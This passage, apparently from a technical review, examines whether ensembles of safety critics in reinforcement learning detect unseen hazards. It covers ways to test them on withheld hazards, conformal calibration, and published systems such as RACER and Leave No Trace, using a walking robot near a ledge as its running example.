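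EDAC has a more basic limitation for the walking robot. It varies how critics respond to new actions, which does not directly make them disagree about a familiar action in a new place, such as an ordinary step at the ledge. A penalty on gradients with respect to the image features would be closer to what the robot needs, if those features encode the drop.

### What repulsion costs

Because the members repel each other during training, a builder can't train them separately and combine them later. In tests by Trinh and colleagues, input-gradient repulsion also slowed training, from about 31 seconds per pass through the data to about 101. To save time, they suggest calculating the repulsion less often or on only part of each batch.

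Repelling only the last layers takes much less computation. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, found that such ensembles made predictions faster than the other uncertainty methods he compared, including separate networks. That would suit a robot with a small onboard processor, if the shared features are good enough.

The strength and width of the repulsion also need tuning. Too little repulsion has no effect, and too much causes underfitting wherever it reaches recorded states. A builder can detect underfitting by checking the critics' errors on ordinary steps kept out of training. Finding the right spread at unseen states is harder, because the builder's own choice of strength and kernel determines the spread there.

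Like random priors, repulsion artificially creates disagreement that need not match the error. If it raises some critics' predictions and lowers others' by equal amounts, the mean prediction at the ledge stays at 0.05. With *k* = 1 and a threshold of 0.4, the filter then blocks the step only if the spread exceeds 0.35. Repulsion can make a filter cautious about the kinds of states the builder chose, but it adds no information about which of those states are dangerous.

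## Testing the ensemble on states withheld from training

The spread depends partly on the builder's own choices, such as the prior scale or the strength of the repulsion. To find out whether it predicts errors, the builder needs states that are new to the critics but whose outcomes are known. One way to get them is to remove a hazard from the training data.

### Withholding a whole hazard

For this test, the walking robot needs recordings that include ledges, perhaps from a simulator. The builder then follows these steps:

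1. Remove every transition in which a ledge is in view, including the harmless ones.
2. Train all members from scratch on the remaining data, with the settings planned for the final ensemble. The removed data must not influence any shared encoder or threshold either.
3. Collect a few hundred states near ledges, with the actions that the policy proposes there.
4. Carry out each action in simulation and let the policy continue until the robot falls or 50 steps have passed. At a discount of 0.9, a fall after that adds less than 0.01 to the cost.
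5. Compare the members' predictions with these outcomes, and their errors with their spread.
6. Put the ledges back, withhold a different hazard and repeat.

Where the outcome depends on chance, one run is not enough to estimate a state's risk. If the true risk is 0.3, the failure rate over 20 runs still has a standard error of 0.10. In tests on a real robot, a harness and a low ledge above a mat make the falls safe.

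Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, obtained true outcomes in a similar way. They picked one state at random from each recorded run and simulated the safety policy from there. If a simulation reached its time limit without a failure, they used the value function's own prediction for the rest of the outcome, so the limit has to be long enough that this prediction hardly affects the result.

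Withholding a hazard from training tests the method of building critics rather than the finished critics, which will train on every recorded hazard. A hazard used to tune the ensemble also can't provide a fair final test. If a builder adjusts the prior scale until the ensemble detects ledges, the final test needs a different hazard that has not been used before.

### Why random transitions make an easy test

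Withholding a random 20% of the transitions is simpler, but it makes the ensemble look better than it is. For 96% of the withheld steps, the critics have trained on the step just before or after, which has a nearly identical image and posture from a fraction of a second away. Every ledge in the test data probably appears in the training data too.

A random hold-out measures how well the critics interpolate between closely spaced recorded steps. The critics will tend to be accurate and to agree on these held-out states, but that is little evidence of how they will perform on a new hazard.

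### What to measure

To compute the **error correlation**, the builder subtracts the true cost from each prediction, correlates the errors of every pair of members across the withheld states, and averages the results. An ordinary correlation ignores any error that is constant across states. If every ledge step has a true cost of 1 and all critics predict about 0.05, all are off by about 0.95, but the correlation could be near zero because it reflects only the small variations around that shared error. Dividing the average product of two members' errors by their average squared error, without subtracting the means, gives a value above 0.99 here.

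**The rank correlation of spread with error** shows whether the ensemble is least certain where it is most wrong. The builder ranks the states by spread and by the size of the mean prediction's error, then correlates the two rankings. Dividing every spread by 100 would leave the correlation unchanged, so it doesn't test whether the spreads are the right size. It can also mislead if the builder pools floors with ledges. Spread and error may both be larger at ledges, which produces a high correlation even if the spread is no larger at badly misjudged ledges than at well-judged ones. So the builder should also calculate the correlation for the ledges alone.

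**The joint-miss rate** is the share of unsafe withheld states that every member rates as safe. It depends on the threshold and can differ from the filter's own miss rate. If the threshold is 0.4 and the critics output 0.38, 0.38, 0.38, 0.38 and 0.20, all five rate the state as safe, but the upper bound with *k* = 1 is 0.42, so the filter blocks the step. With the mean rule, the filter can miss states that one or two members correctly flagged. The builder should therefore count the filter's misses as well.

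**False alarms on familiar states** are harmless steps that the filter blocks in states like those it was trained on. Without this measure, a filter that blocks everything would look perfect. A low false-alarm rate on the usual floor doesn't show how often the robot would stop at a patterned carpet, so the test should also include some harmless unfamiliar states.

### An invented example with 400 ledge states

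In this invented example, the builder tests five critics on 400 withheld unsafe states, and each critic misses 80 of them, or 20%. If the misses were independent, all five would miss a given state with probability 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, so the builder would expect about 0.13 states missed by all five among the 400.

The builder finds 60 joint misses, a rate of 15%. The 95% interval is about 11.5% to 18.5%, far above the rate expected if the critics erred independently. Three quarters of each critic's misses are joint misses, and the correlation between any two critics' misses is at least 0.69.

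The interval is valid only if the 400 states are independent. If they came from 20 ledges with 20 nearly identical states each, the evidence would be closer to 20 independent observations, and the interval would run from about 0 to 31%. It is therefore better to spread the tests over many ledges.

At a typical joint miss, the critics might output 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.06, as they did at the first ledge. The spread is 0.0063, so *k* would have to be about 55 for the upper bound to reach 0.4. On an ordinary floor with a mean of 0.03 and a spread of 0.01, the same *k* gives an upper bound of 0.58, so the robot could not walk at all.

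Adding more critics would not help either. If the new critics' predictions varied as little as the first five's, the highest prediction among 500 critics would average about 0.07. The builder has to change what the critics learn from or how they differ from one another.

### Turning past errors into a margin

True outcomes can also help set the threshold. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns errors on known cases into a margin for new ones. The builder takes, for example, 99 states that the critics did not train on and records the shortfall for each, which is how far the true cost exceeded the ensemble's prediction, counting overestimates as zero. If the 95th smallest shortfall is 0.12, the filter adds 0.12 to every later prediction before comparing it with 0.4.

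If a new state comes from the same source as the 99 calibration states, its shortfall is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It is therefore at most 0.12 with a probability of at least 95%, however good or bad the critics are. Formally, the calibration states and the new state must be exchangeable, meaning that they would be equally likely in any order. A 95% margin needs at least 19 calibration states. Even with 99, the margin's true coverage varies around 95% from one calibration set to another, with a standard deviation of about two percentage points.

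Tabbara and colleagues took only one state from each run, because neighbouring states in a run resemble each other too closely to be exchangeable with states from other runs.

What the method guarantees depends on the calibration data:

- Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, calibrated a limit on disagreement with familiar runs. For their simulated car, they used 500 runs and chose the limit so that, in at least 95% of new familiar runs, at least 95% of the steps would stay below it. This limits false alarms but gives no guarantee about misses.
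- *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) calibrated on runs that ended in a spill, so its guarantee is about detecting unsafe runs of the same kind.
- *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector, used only normal episodes and treats its error level as approximate, because it leaves out the correction for a small sample.

A builder who wants a guarantee about missed falls therefore needs recorded falls.

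None of these guarantees extends to a new kind of hazard. If the 99 calibration states all came from floors, a ledge comes from a different distribution, and its shortfall could be larger than all of theirs. With a prediction of 0.05 and a margin of 0.12, the filter would compare 0.17 with the threshold and let the robot walk over the edge. Including ledges in the calibration data doesn't fully solve this, because the guarantee is an average over all states. If ledges make up 1% of states, the filter could miss every one of them and still be right 95% of the time. The builder can calibrate separately for ledges, but can't do this for a hazard that nobody has recorded.

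A filter also changes which states the robot visits. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that this may break exchangeability, so they add a second stage that runs the finished filter from new starting states and calibrates on whole runs. The starting states must still come from the conditions in which the robot will work.

The method gives each ensemble member its own margin, then applies the minimum rule, which allows an action if it is safe according to at least one member's calibrated prediction. If each of five margins fails 5% of the time, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 25%, so the ensemble can have a weaker guarantee than a single member.

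Calibration may not determine the value of *k*. *UNIQ* divides the spread of its reward critics by a conformal scale factor, but describes this as a rescaling for each task that gives no guarantee for each state. It still had to choose the weight of the uncertainty penalty for each task. With a weight of 1, the score was 77.4 on one walking dataset and 13.7 on one hopping dataset, in runs with a single random seed. The coverage also holds only at the time of calibration, so a builder has to recalibrate after any further training.

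### Published tests with missing regions

Seo and colleagues ran a test similar to the procedure above. Their simulated car moves at constant speed and can only steer. It fails if it enters a strip along either of two opposite edges of the map, which it never did in the 1,000 training runs. Because the car's true state is just its position and heading, a solver could calculate the states from which the car could still avoid failure.

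Ten networks predicted what would happen next from an internal summary of the camera image. When they disagreed by more than the limit, the step counted as a failure in training. A single safety value function learned from these results.

| Warning signal | Unsafe states rated safe | Safe states rated safe |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, calibrated limit | 5% | 93% |
| Disagreement, limit raised by 0.3 | 56% | 99% |
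| Disagreement, limit lowered by 0.3 | 3% | 85% |
| How rare the predicted state is | 44% | 99% |

Disagreement can therefore reveal a hazard absent from the data, provided the limit is well chosen. Rarity was a poor signal because the model tended to predict familiar-looking states even after unfamiliar actions. But the whole withheld region was dangerous, so a signal that detects only novelty would do as well in this test as one that detects danger. The ten networks also predicted movement rather than cost, so the results don't show how often several safety critics would miss the same state.

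A second experiment placed an obstacle in the middle of the map and varied how much information the training data contained about it. Every training set included 1,000 expert runs that avoided danger and a number of random runs, some of which hit the obstacle. The table gives the balanced accuracy of the safety value function with and without the disagreement signal.

| Random runs added | Without disagreement | With disagreement |
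|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 500 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Disagreement among the critics was most useful when the hazard was missing from the training data, and made no difference once the data covered it well. A builder can repeat this test by returning ledges to the training data a few at a time.

Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested an actual ensemble of value functions. They removed every transition into one corner of a 5 × 5 grid and trained members that differed only in their initial values and the randomness of training. The members disagreed more about the missing corner than about visited cells. However, each member was a table with a separate entry for each cell, so training on other cells could not change the initial disagreement about the corner, whereas it can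 in neural critics. The experiment also did not compare the disagreement with the error.

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) in effect withheld actions instead of places. It trained ensembles on a million transitions from an expert, then had a policy choose the actions on which the ensemble members disagreed least. A perfect measure of uncertainty would have led the policy to imitate the expert. Ensembles of 4 and 10 members both failed to produce this result, though the larger one estimated uncertainty more accurately. This design needs no true outcomes, so it is an easy first check for a safety critic.

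Two related tests described earlier do not give a joint-miss rate. Hou and colleagues measured whether disagreement located a missing region, and Zanger and colleagues measured the returns of an agent that could reject uncertain tasks.

### From symptom to next change

If the ensemble does badly, the pattern of its spread suggests what to change. To see the second pattern in the table, the builder should keep the transitions that end at the first sight of a ledge and remove only the later ones, so that the steps just before the ledge have targets that depend on an unseen state.

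| Symptom | Likely cause | Next change |
|---|---|---|
| Low spread everywhere, with large errors on the withheld hazard | The features do not separate the hazard from familiar states, or the members differ too little | Compare the features of both kinds of state. If they match, change the encoder. If they differ, try separate networks, a larger prior or repulsion |
| Low spread only upstream of unseen states | A common target | Give each member a separate target |
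| Spread fades during training, with no new data about the hazard | Identical batches, weight decay or a buffer that has lost its falls | Use separate batches, less decay or anchors, and keep some falls permanently |
| High spread unrelated to error | Priors or repulsion that are too strong, noise carried back by separate targets, or an undertrained member | Check each member's error on familiar states, then weaken the artificial disagreement or collect outcomes where the spread is high |

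Low spread does not always require a new ensemble. In Kirsch's experiments, wider networks disagreed less but ranked unfamiliar images slightly better. If the rank correlation is good and only the scale is wrong, a lower limit on the spread may be enough. The builder should change one thing at a time and repeat the test after each change, because a fix such as a larger prior can turn the first symptom into the last.

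### Hazards that nobody withheld

The test covers only hazards that someone thought to withhold. A builder who tests ledges, stairs and wet floors learns nothing definite about a glass door or an escalator. Withholding several very different hazards at least shows how much the joint-miss rate varies. If it is 2% for stairs, 15% for ledges and 60% for wet floors, the average does not reliably predict the rate for a new hazard, and the builder has no strong reason to expect a rate below 60%.

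## What ensembles have achieved in safe reinforcement learning

Few published systems have been tested by withholding a hazard from training and counting how often the ensemble members miss it together. Most papers compare whole systems and report how often each agent failed. An agent can fail less often because the members disagree in the right places, but also because it has simply become more cautious. Suppose five critics had a spread of 0.1 at every state. Using their upper bound with *k* = 1 would then lead to the same decisions as using their mean and lowering the threshold from 0.4 to 0.3, so the spread would add no information.

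### Leave No Trace and its three abort rules

Eysenbach and colleagues trained two policies together. One attempts the task, and the other, the reset policy, returns the robot to its starting position. An ensemble of critics predicts how well the reset policy would do after each proposed action, so a high value marks the action as safe. If the prediction is too low, the reset policy takes over at once (an early abort). If the reset policy fails, a person has to reset the robot (a hard reset).

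Their most striking result is a 78% cut in hard resets in a gridworld, a small maze of squares, when they raised the threshold for an early abort from 0 to 0.4. The agent had five critics at both thresholds, so this result measures the effect of caution, not of the ensemble. On a simulated arm that pushes a puck, where predictions range from 0 to 100, raising the threshold to 80 cut hard resets by 33% with almost no change in reward.

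A separate test on the puck task varied the number of critics from 1 to 50. With one critic, the agent failed to learn the task and still needed many hard resets. Among ensembles, adding critics slightly reduced the number of hard resets and did not affect the reward. The extra critics may have helped mainly by making the agent more cautious. By default, these experiments used the pessimistic rule, which aborts if the lowest prediction is below the threshold. The lowest of many predictions tends to be lower than the lowest of a few, so a larger ensemble tends to abort earlier even if its members are no better at recognising danger.

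In an appendix, Eysenbach and colleagues compare the optimistic, mean and pessimistic rules for combining the ensemble's predictions. In the gridworld, only the optimistic rule explored efficiently, and the other two failed to solve the task at higher thresholds. On the simulated robots, the choice of rule made little difference to hard resets or reward. They suggest that the ensemble helps mostly by making predictions less biased in new states, whichever rule is used.

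Strongly correlated predictions would produce the same result. If 20 critics all output between 30 and 34 and the threshold is 10, every rule allows the action. The rules can only differ when the threshold falls between the lowest and highest predictions, which rarely happens if the critics nearly agree. The paper does not report the spread of the predictions, so the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

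Two of the simulated robots ran on raised platforms and could jump off the edge, like the walking robot at its ledge. But they fell off during training, so the critics had data about the edge. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one and needed a hard reset.

### Upper bounds on cost during policy training

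Wu and colleagues use cost critics to train the policy, not to block individual actions. The policy maximises predicted reward minus λ times predicted cost, and the weight λ rises when predicted cost is above a set limit and falls when it is below. An underestimate therefore makes the policy favour actions that have a higher cost than predicted, and it can also lower λ when λ should rise. For example, if the limit is 25, the true cost is 30 and the critic predicts 22, λ falls even though the true cost is over the limit.

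They replaced the single prediction with the upper bound of an ensemble. The ensemble had four cost critics for simulated locomotion with a speed limit and six for navigation among obstacles. The critics had the same architecture and data but different initial weights and separate targets. The value of *k* was 0.5 in all tasks except one, where it was 0.8.

To check the predictions, they ran the current policy for 100 episodes and measured its discounted cost. A standard method with no upper bound severely underestimated the cost. With *k* = 2, the upper bound generally stayed above the measured cost. This is a useful test of the estimate as a whole, but it covers only states that the policy normally visits.

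In one navigation task, PointButton2, the upper bound did not overestimate the cost early in training, so it provided the least caution when the agent had little experience of harm. Wu and colleagues attribute the lack of overestimation to how rarely costs occur in this task. Their explanation fits the earlier argument that when the data contain no costly steps, all members predict almost zero and their spread is too small to raise the bound.

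Setting *k* to 0 led to significantly more violations, and in two navigation tasks the agent never learned a policy that met the limit. This ablation keeps all the critics and removes only the caution, so it shows that the caution is important, but not that it has to vary with the spread. The variation doesn't affect λ, because the update uses the average upper bound over a batch, and replacing every spread with the batch average would give the same λ. The variation can help only when the policy compares actions, by steering it away from those on which the critics disagree. No experiment in the paper compares the upper bound with a fixed margin.

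The spread has one practical advantage over a fixed margin. It shrank towards zero during training while the upper bound approached the measured cost, so the agent became less cautious as it gained experience. A fixed margin would have kept reducing the reward. The overall results were not very sensitive to the number of critics, although larger ensembles generally had lower costs, most clearly in a harder navigation task.

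The complete method also includes a penalty that stabilises the policy near the cost limit, and removing this penalty caused severe swings in performance. Comparisons with other methods therefore measure the combined effect of both parts. The method updates its networks more often than competing methods normally do, but this probably does not explain its better safety, because giving those methods more updates raised their rewards without helping them meet the cost limits.

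Wu and colleagues also tested the method on an advertising platform that bids for slots on behalf of 47,244 advertisers. A violation occurred when an advertiser's return on its spending fell short of a target. In the fourth week, the method had a violation rate of 17.3%, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for four other methods, and brought in more than twice the payments of any of them. This is evidence that the method works at scale, but the test did not include a version without the ensemble.

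### RACER and the worst tenth of outcomes

*RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) trained a small off-road car to drive fast without rolling over. Its critics predict reward rather than cost, but their predictions still carry information about safety because a rollover ends the attempt and all further reward. Each critic outputs a probability distribution over returns and learns from a separate target. The policy maximises the conditional value at risk, here the average of the worst 10% of outcomes in the critics' pooled distribution.

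Suppose four of five critics predict a return of 10 with certainty, while the fifth predicts a 30% chance of a crash with a return of 0 and a 70% chance of a return of 10. The pooled distribution has a 6% chance of a crash and a mean return of 9.4. The worst 10% of its outcomes average 4, because six tenths of them are crashes. If each critic's worst 10% were calculated separately, the values would be 10 for four critics and 0 for the fifth, with an average of 8. Pooling first gives much more weight to a crash that only one critic predicts. If none of the five predicts a crash, both calculations give 10.

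The car also starts with a low speed limit, which training raises only as far as the critics' worst 10% of outcomes allow. The table gives the average number of failures over 250,000 training steps, with five runs per version.

| Version | Car on flat ground | Car on bumpy ground | Simulated cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method with no safety mechanism | 287 | 363 | 152 |
| One safety critic that rejects risky actions | 245 | 265 | 63 |
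| RACER | 69 | 100 | 11 |
| RACER without epistemic uncertainty | 122 | 165 | 23 |
| RACER without the adaptive speed limit | 108 | 152 | 26 |

When Stachowicz and Levine removed epistemic uncertainty from RACER, about three quarters of its improvement over the standard method remained on both kinds of ground. The other quarter is still a substantial gain, but it can't be attributed to the ensemble alone, because the ablation covers both the ensemble and an extra training term that widens the predicted distributions for actions beyond the current limit. The paper doesn't compare the two directly.

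The extra term may help even when the critics agree. Suppose that for an action faster than the limit, the term spreads every critic's prediction evenly between 0 and 10. The worst 10% then average 0.5, and the policy avoids the action even though all five critics output the same distribution. This works well for a car because its designers know that faster actions are usually riskier, but they have no similar rule for judging whether an unfamiliar camera image is dangerous.

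Shortly before a car rolled over in one recorded case, only one ensemble member had predicted the danger. The mean prediction stayed high, while the average of the worst 10% dropped sharply. The members' disagreement was useful, but the warning came too late to prevent the rollover, and without that one member the whole ensemble would have failed to predict it.

On a real one-tenth-scale car, RACER failed twice during training and the standard method failed four times. Two of the standard method's failures happened above 2 metres per second, but neither of RACER's did. RACER also reached a higher speed. The failure counts are too small to show much about the ensemble. The rollovers in simulation were also a familiar hazard, because the critics trained on dozens of them.

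### A warning that the switching rule did not use

*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* describes an agent that first trains a safety policy in simulation and then explores under its protection. One ensemble predicts how long the safety policy would take to return the agent to a safe region, and another predicts how close the agent would come to failure on the way. The agent uses these predictions to decide when to hand control to the safety policy.

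In the main test, a cart had to move to various positions while balancing a pole. The best trade-off between safety and performance used a limit of 70 steps for handing control to the safety policy and 30 for handing it back. With these limits, the agent made at most 27 mistakes in 500,000 steps of exploration, and in some runs it made none. With the more cautious setting of 30 for both limits, it made no mistakes in any run but reached few of its goals.

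Every mistake with the 70 and 30 limits happened after the safety policy had taken over, so the switch came too late. In a typical failure, the critics disagreed strongly before the mistake. The switching rule averaged each critic's own worst 10% of outcomes. This is the version that gives 8 in the RACER example, and it lets critics that predict safety outweigh one that predicts danger. The paper proposes adding disagreement to the rule, which seems sensible, but a typical failure does not show how often the critics disagree just as strongly when nothing goes wrong.

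The results also depended heavily on the pretraining run. Exploration with one of the four pretrained safety policies led to no mistakes in three attempts, while the worst policy led to more than 25. An ensemble doesn't average out this variation, because all its members evaluate the same safety policy and learn from the same run's data. Averaging over it would require several complete pretraining runs, which takes far more computation than adding critics to one run.

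### Ensembles tested with missing data

Seo and colleagues report the strongest results on missing hazards. The ten networks in their ensemble predict the next internal state of one pretrained world model, so they are not safety critics. If that model represents a ledge and a floor in the same way, nothing about the ledge would make the networks' predictions diverge.

The design avoids the problem of all the networks predicting zero cost. Each network predicts the next internal state, so every recorded step provides a training signal, even the harmless ones. All ten networks therefore have to fit a complicated function, and they can extrapolate it in different ways.

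Hou and colleagues tested cost critics with a region missing from the data. They add the critics' disagreement to the policy's penalty during training, so fewer violations could result from the larger penalty alone. The missing-region test is better evidence about the ensemble, because a constant penalty could not have located that region.

Shithil and Liu still provide the closest thing to a direct comparison of one safety critic with several under changed conditions. Under those conditions, their ensemble lost its advantage in flagging unsafe runs. This fits the theory of strongly correlated errors, but they tested only three manipulation tasks.

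### One critic with an uncertainty score

An ensemble is not the only way to make a cost estimate depend on uncertainty. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, trained a single critic, the Uncertain Safety Critic, and calculated an uncertainty score for each recorded step in a training batch:

$$u=g^{\top}\Bigl(\sum_i g_i g_i^{\top}+\delta I\Bigr)^{-1}g$$

Here *g* is the gradient of the critic's output at that step with respect to its weights, the $g_i$ are the gradients at all steps in the batch, δ is a small constant and *I* is the identity matrix. The score is high if few other steps in the batch would change the weights in the same direction.

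Suppose a batch contains 100 identical floor steps and one ramp step. All the gradients have length 1, the ramp step's gradient has a cosine of 0.95 with the floor steps' gradient, and δ is 0.01. The score *u* is then 0.01 for a floor step and 0.91 for the ramp step. Training adds a term intended to raise predicted costs, weighted by the logarithm of 1 + *u*, so the weight is about 65 times as large on the ramp as on the floor. The weight doubles if the predicted cost is above the batch average.

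As with the spread of a wide-network ensemble, the formula contains no recorded costs, and the score's size depends on a design choice. With δ = 1, the ramp's score would fall to about 0.10.

The method calculates the score only during training, for recorded steps. When the agent acts, it compares only the predicted cost with a limit. The walking robot's only possible warning at its first ledge would therefore be the cost the trained critic extrapolates.

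A second part of the method could make matters worse there. It takes the most uncertain recorded steps and trains the critic towards the costs of their nearest confident neighbours, giving closer neighbours more weight. If one neighbour is at distance 1 with a cost of 0 and another is at distance 3 with a cost of 1, the new target is 0.25. If all the neighbours are harmless floor steps, the target is 0. In the published tests, this part of the method lowered costs on average, for example from 8.0 to 6.3 in one task, but it assumes that unfamiliar steps resemble their neighbours.

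Bethell and colleagues report about 40% fewer safety violations than an agent with no safety mechanism on a navigation task called CarButton1. Their table shows average results during training on that task, where the cost limit was 5.

| Method | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 9.5 | 6.2 |
| Ordinary safety critic | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Conservative safety critic | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Uncertain Safety Critic | 6.0 | 6.4 |

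The reduction from 9.5 to 6.0 is 37%. An ordinary safety critic achieved the same reduction, and the conservative one, which follows the design of Bharadhwaj and colleagues, had a slightly lower cost. On this task, the uncertainty score gave a higher reward at a similar cost. The reported variation in cost, between 2 and 3, is much larger than the differences between the three safety critics.

In ten test runs on the same task after training, the average cost was 15.9 with the Uncertain Safety Critic and 7.9 with the conservative critic, both well above the limit. However, the agent with the conservative critic completed the task in only 70% of runs, compared with 100% for the agent with the Uncertain Safety Critic.

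Bethell and colleagues also plotted the critic's errors against its uncertainty score, *u*. The errors grew almost steadily with *u*, and leaving out the least certain predictions lowered the average error. Few studies of safety critics include this check. A builder could apply it to an ensemble by replacing *u* with the spread of the members' predictions. The check would be more informative if run on a hazard withheld from training.

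### Ensembles of reward critics beside a single cost critic

Some recent systems are called ensemble methods although their ensembles don't judge safety. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) uses several pairs of reward critics but only one cost critic. The cost critic predicts a distribution of costs, and the policy is trained to keep the average of the worst outcomes low.

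The reward critics are all trained toward the same target, the average of the lower predictions from each pair. To keep the critics different, the training method adds independent random noise to their weights at every update. In a linear critic, this noise also moves the weights in directions that no recorded step constrains. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.00001 per update, the weights drift by about 0.01 along such a direction over a million updates, whereas ordinary training would not move them along it.

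Keswani and colleagues report the lowest cost in 7 of 10 benchmark tasks, and costs 19% to 63% lower than those of leading methods in tasks with a speed limit. These gains can't come from disagreement between cost critics, because their method has only one. They also tried adding the noise to the cost critic, but this destabilised training, made the estimates of the worst outcomes inaccurate and led to violations.

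That result suggests that noise can harm cost critics, but it doesn't test diversity because it comes from a single critic, where noise can only make the prediction less accurate. In an ensemble of five, some of the noise would cancel in the mean and the rest would add to the spread. The cost critic also had to learn a whole distribution, which may be more sensitive to noise than a single expected cost.

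The design protects the agent from a poor cost critic because the weight λ responds to the costs of recent episodes, not to the critic's predictions. If the critic fails to predict a hazard, λ still rises once the agent has encountered it. This is a sensible safeguard in a simulator, but it does little for a physical robot if the first encounter, such as a fall from a ledge, damages it.

### The systems side by side

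The table summarises how each system trains its critics and uses their outputs. It also includes latent Q-barrier shielding, introduced at the start.

| System | Members and what they share | Learning target | Use of the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eysenbach and colleagues | 5 critics in the gridworld and usually 20 on robots, with shared data | Not stated | Hands control to the reset policy, usually if the lowest prediction is too low |
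| Wu and colleagues | 4 or 6 cost critics with the same data and architecture | Separate | Upper bound in policy training |
| Stachowicz and Levine | Reward critics, number not stated, with shared data | Separate | Worst 10% of pooled outcomes in policy training and the speed limit |
| *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* | Two ensembles with identical batches | Common in one, separate in the other | Switches to a safety policy |
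| Seo and colleagues | 10 predictors on one pretrained world model | Next internal state | High disagreement counts as a failure |
| Hou and colleagues | 5 cost critics with randomly dropped samples | Common | Disagreement adds to the penalty in policy training |
| Latent Q-barrier shielding | 4 cost critics | Maximum of two critics | Maximum screens each action |
| Keswani and colleagues | Several reward critics with shared data, but 1 cost critic | Common for the reward critics | Worst predicted costs in policy training |
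| Bethell and colleagues | 1 cost critic | Its own prediction | Predicted cost screens each action |

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* makes its critics' cost estimates more cautious by discarding the lowest predicted costs from the target. This raises the estimates even if the ensemble members agree completely, so fewer violations would not by themselves show that the members differed.

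The next table covers the systems that use an ensemble to help judge safety and have results relevant to the ensemble's contribution.

| System | Main safety result | What the closest ablation changed | Hazard missing from training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eysenbach and colleagues | Half as many hard resets on the puck task as with a reset after every episode | Number of critics | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Fewer violations than competing methods during training | The caution term, with all critics kept | No |
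| Stachowicz and Levine | 69 failures instead of 287 on flat ground | The ensemble and a second source of uncertainty together | No |
| *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* | At most 27 mistakes with the cart, far fewer than without a safety policy | The second ensemble and the switching limits | No |
| Seo and colleagues | 5% of unsafe states allowed, against 44% with a measure of rarity | The warning signal | Yes |
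| Hou and colleagues | Missing region located better than by control ensembles | The data available to the critics | Yes, but without a measure of error |

Several of these studies looked at diversity. Wu and colleagues tracked the spread during training, and Stachowicz and Levine showed the individual members' predictions before a rollover. But the table includes no error correlations or joint-miss rates, so its results do not show how often the members were wrong together.

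### Separating disagreement from general caution

A fair test would compare methods that are equally cautious in familiar situations. As an invented example, suppose a single critic blocks 2% of harmless familiar steps and catches 60% of unsafe steps at a withheld hazard, while an ensemble with an upper bound blocks 6% and catches 72%. If lowering the single critic's threshold from 0.4 to 0.3 makes it block 6% of the harmless steps and catch 70% of the unsafe ones, the ensemble's advantage at equal caution is 2 percentage points rather than 12.

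A second control keeps the whole ensemble but shuffles the spreads. At each decision, the builder adds *k* times a spread drawn at random from those recorded at many states, instead of the current one. The average caution stays roughly the same, but it no longer depends on the state. If the shuffled version catches as many unsafe steps as the original, the disagreement doesn't help identify where the danger is. The builder can run this test on stored predictions, without retraining.

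For methods that use the spread in policy training, the equivalent control adds a fixed margin equal to the average of *k* times the spread. The builder would have to retrain the policy and update the margin as the spread shrinks. Otherwise the fixed-margin version would be more cautious late in training and would probably earn less reward for that reason alone.

### Prior functions, anchors and repulsion in safety critics

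Nobody seems to have published a direct test of prior functions, anchors or repulsion in an ensemble of safety critics. The evidence for these remedies comes from reward critics, exploration and image classification, and it only partly transfers to safety critics.

The closest experiment is the repulsion test by Danesh and colleagues. It serves much the same purpose as a safety critic, because the variance of the reward critics helps determine whether a policy is ready for the robot. But the test does this once, before deployment, using a whole dataset. A safety filter has to assess each step as it comes, and the robot can fall if the critics all miss the same danger even once.

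The diversity penalty of An and colleagues clearly affected what the policy learned, since it removed the need for many extra reward critics. But their policy used the lowest predicted reward, so it could benefit from more cautious estimates overall even if the critics' disagreement did not match their errors. In a safety filter, the same penalty could raise the upper bound for both harmless and dangerous steps.

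RACER's extra training term provides some evidence that adding uncertainty artificially can help in a system built for safety. Like repulsion, the term changes predictions for chosen unfamiliar actions without data on their outcomes. Removing both the term and the ensemble raised failures on flat ground from 69 to 122. The term had the advantage of using a known risky direction, which a random prior lacks.

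There are also reasons to expect remedies to work less well for safety critics than for reward critics. Where costs are rare, the spread of the ensemble's predictions at unseen states depends almost entirely on the remedy's settings, and a filter can't correct a false alarm by visiting the state because it blocks the way there. In the noise experiment by Keswani and colleagues, a method that helped reward critics made the cost critic less accurate.

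A direct test would be fairly simple to set up. The builder could train ordinary cost critics, critics with prior functions, anchored critics and critics with repulsion on the same data, all with separate networks and targets. After adjusting each version to block the same share of harmless familiar steps, the builder would compare how often each one misses a hazard withheld from training. PointButton2 would be a good place to start because costs are rare there and Wu and colleagues' ordinary ensemble did not overestimate them early in training.
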